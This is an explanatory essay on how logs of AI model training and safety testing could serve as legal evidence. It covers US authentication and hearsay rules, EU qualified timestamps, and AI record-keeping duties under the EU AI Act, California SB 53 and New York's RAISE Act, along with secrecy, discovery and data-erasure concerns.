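Before an American court considers a record, the party offering it must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. For a computer record, the party can do this by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results.

Authenticating such a record used to mean bringing somebody to court. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, prosecutors wanted to use a WikiLeaks page saved by the Wayback Machine, which also preserved the first version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. According to *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), the judge would admit the page only if the archive's records custodian came from San Francisco to Maryland to testify.

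Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains how two rules, in effect since 1 December 2017, let a written certificate replace that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, and its drafting committee had hashes in mind. The committee's notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that an original and a copy with the same hash are highly unlikely to differ. A qualified person can therefore compare the hashes and certify that they match.

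Suppose a developer wants to prove that checkpoint 41 refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests on 3 March. One certificate states that the copy of the log in court has the same hash as the stored log. Another describes how the testing program records its scores automatically. The developer gives the other side reasonable notice and lets it inspect the log and both certificates. If the other side doesn't object to the log's authenticity, nobody has to come to court to establish it.

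The person who certifies the record must be qualified but need not be independent, so the developer's own engineer could do it. The operator of a log witness could also certify how its computer records the time, and would be harder to accuse of bias. Neither rule requires American courts to presume that a timestamp is correct, so the developer may still have to defend the date.

According to the committee, a certificate for a spreadsheet proves only that it came from the computer in question, so the other side can still argue that its figures are unreliable. Likewise, a defendant can accept that a certified copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the files there. For checkpoint 41, the certificates would get the log admitted as evidence, but the developer would still have to persuade the jury that the test happened and that its score is right.

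The rule against hearsay is another obstacle. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. A score that a program records automatically is not hearsay, because a machine is not a person. An engineer's note that "we restarted because a chip failed" is hearsay if a party offers it to prove why the run restarted, and authenticating the log does not make the note admissible for that purpose.

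In *United States v. Browne*, an appeal court made a similar distinction about Facebook messages. Facebook's business records could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but could not verify the content, because Facebook did not check or rely on it. A log witness is in almost the same position as Facebook.

Companies can often get staff notes admitted under the business records exception to the hearsay rule, if employees who knew the facts made the notes at the time as a regular part of their work. A judge can still exclude notes that look untrustworthy, so a log that engineers use every day should do better than one kept only for use in court. The same note may be easier to use against the developer than in its favour, because a company's own statements are not hearsay when an opponent offers them against it.

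A training log from 2026 also will not become easier to admit once it is 20 years old. Courts used to accept statements in any authentic document at least that old as evidence that the statements were true. The committee feared a flood of old and unreliable electronic files, so it limited this exception to documents from before 1998.

### What a European timestamp proves

The EU has a stronger rule on dates. Its eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, distinguishes ordinary timestamps from "qualified" ones. A qualified timestamp comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and supervises. The provider must use an accurate clock and bind the time to the data so that any change to the data can be detected. A free timestamp service can use almost the same technology, but without the official check on the provider.

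Courts across the EU must presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data bound to them is intact. The other side can dispute this but bears the burden of proof. Britain kept the presumption in its own version of the law after leaving the EU, but dropped the paragraph on recognition between member states. The European Commission describes the purpose of these timestamps in the same narrow terms, as accurate times and intact documents, in a 2025 regulation on the clocks and technical standards behind them.

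If the developer gets a qualified timestamp on its log's root at 6 p.m. on 3 March, a European court would presume that the root existed by then and has not changed since. An inclusion proof would show that the root covers the entry about checkpoint 41, and an expert could explain the proof to the judge. The presumption would not cover who wrote the entry, when the test took place, or whether the model refused anything.

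Ordinary timestamps, Bitcoin anchors and log witnesses' countersignatures get no such presumption. But a court cannot reject an electronic timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, so the developer can still use one and prove it is reliable. Buying qualified timestamps as well would be sensible for a few important entries, such as the test plan and the final weights.

A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added a similar presumption for qualified electronic ledgers. Courts must presume that the ledger's entries are intact and in the right order. One or more approved providers must create and manage the ledger, so a developer could not run one alone. A qualified ledger is the closest thing in European law to a witnessed log, though again courts don't have to presume that the entries are true.

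### What developers must record

Developers of leading models must already keep records by law, but these are mostly reports about a training run rather than logs made during it. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe the training and testing, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from, and how much computing the training used. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask to see it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content.

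The Act places extra duties on providers of models it classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. These providers must test their models and document and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The Act also requires some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs, but these record how a system behaves in use rather than how it was trained.

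The documentation does not have to be tamper-evident, and a developer does not need a witness when writing it. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy available to the authorities for ten years. This resembles the old advice to keep a copy of the notebook in another building. The representative works for the developer and isn't independent, but a copy that predates a change would expose it, as the law firm's copy of Amr Mohsen's notebook did.

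The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to keep their documentation for ten years after release and to protect it from *unintended* alterations. Backups and access controls would satisfy that requirement, but neither would stop a company from altering its own files on purpose. For models with systemic risk, signatories also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and cannot find anyone suitable. These evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't make them witnesses to its training.

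California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and any outside evaluators' role in them. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. That protection may matter more than it seems, because an engineer who saw someone falsify an entry could provide evidence that the log cannot.

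Under the five-year rule, a regulator that asks for the unredacted document in 2030 has no independent way to tell whether the company is handing over the version from 2026. The law could fix this by requiring companies to publish a hash of the unredacted document alongside each redacted one, which would not expose any secret.

New York's RAISE Act moved away from requiring detailed records before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Later amendments replaced most of the text with rules close to California's. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, does not require a tamper-evident log or an outside witness to training.

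Three major proposals to regulate leading models were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator present during a training run could confirm far more than one who reads the documentation a year later.

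### Secrets and security

AI companies have good reasons to resist a detailed log. The most obvious is that it would contain their trade secrets, but the developer can address most of this concern by publishing only hashes. A rival could still learn a little from the number of entries. If a thousand appear overnight, it might guess that a large run has started. To hide this, the developer could publish a new root at fixed times and pad the log to the same number of entries each day, provided that an auditor could later open the padding and confirm that it is empty.

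The developer also has to keep the hashed files where an auditor could reach them. One option is a sealed deposit, in which the developer encrypts the files, leaves the encrypted copy with one organisation, and divides the key among three others so that any two of them can together decrypt the files. The parties agree in advance on what would justify opening the deposit, such as a court order or a serious accident. This arrangement prevents the organisation storing the files from reading them and the developer from deleting them. An inspector would have to open the deposit occasionally to check that it contains the right files.

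Secrecy still has a drawback that neither method removes. Anthropic argues that some facts about its research could help other companies move faster, and on that point the interests of safety and of the company partly coincide. But as Byrne pointed out, this argument is much weaker against letting a few trusted people read the material than against publishing it.

Each new reader of the records is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

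The best protection is to give each witness no more than it needs. A log operator holds only hashes, which are useless to a thief. An evaluator can read sensitive files on the developer's own machines without taking copies away, and Anthropic has provided METR's team with company hardware and desks. This makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer's systems, so a witness who works only on those systems should at least keep its own signed list of the hashes of what it saw.

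### Lawsuits and cost

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A log that lists every training file would be very useful to an author suing for copyright infringement, and an engineer's careless remark could be shown to a jury. The guides to laboratory notebooks raised the same concern.

Refusing to keep a log gives less protection than it seems to, because opponents can still demand the data files, messages and experiment trackers that exist anyway. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant records, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. Judges can also let only the lawyers and experts in the case see trade secrets. An honest company sometimes needs the evidence for its own defense. Upstage could answer the accusation about its Solar model within a day because it had kept its checkpoints.

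This reply doesn't fully work for candid comments. A company that expects every doubt to be quoted in court will tell its staff not to write doubts down, and outsiders would then lose the most informative part of the log. Congress faced a similar problem with medical errors. Under a 2005 law, the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations are largely shielded from use in lawsuits, but ordinary medical records remain open to discovery. A comparable law for AI could protect engineers' explanations of what went wrong but not the hashes, settings or test scores.

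Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The log is cheap, and keeping only a random sample of checkpoints limits the cost of storage. Staff time costs more than hashing, but much less than a training run. METR's team of two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and Anthropic staff also spent time answering questions. A start-up would find that harder to afford, which is a reason to follow California and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

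### Data that people can ask to erase

European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data, but entries in an append-only log cannot be erased. Even a plain hash of an email address may count as personal data, because someone could recover the address by guessing, as with FG-Trac's patient identifiers.

The developer can avoid this by hashing each record in the training data together with a long random number unique to that record, as it would with a test score. Suppose a file has 1,000 records and one person asks for erasure. The developer deletes that person's record and its random number but leaves the hash in the Merkle tree. Without the number, nobody can test guesses against the hash, and an auditor can still check the other 999 records against the original root. Some data protection authorities may not accept this as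 proper erasure because the hash remains, but it is very hard to see what anyone could learn from it.

A dishonest developer could use the same method to destroy evidence, by deleting a batch of copied answers and blaming privacy requests. The log should therefore record how many records the developer erased and when. The developer would keep the requests outside the log for a limited time, so that an auditor could check that the numbers match. If 40,000 records disappeared in the week after a competitor complained, but only twelve people had asked for erasure, the auditor would know to investigate those deletions.
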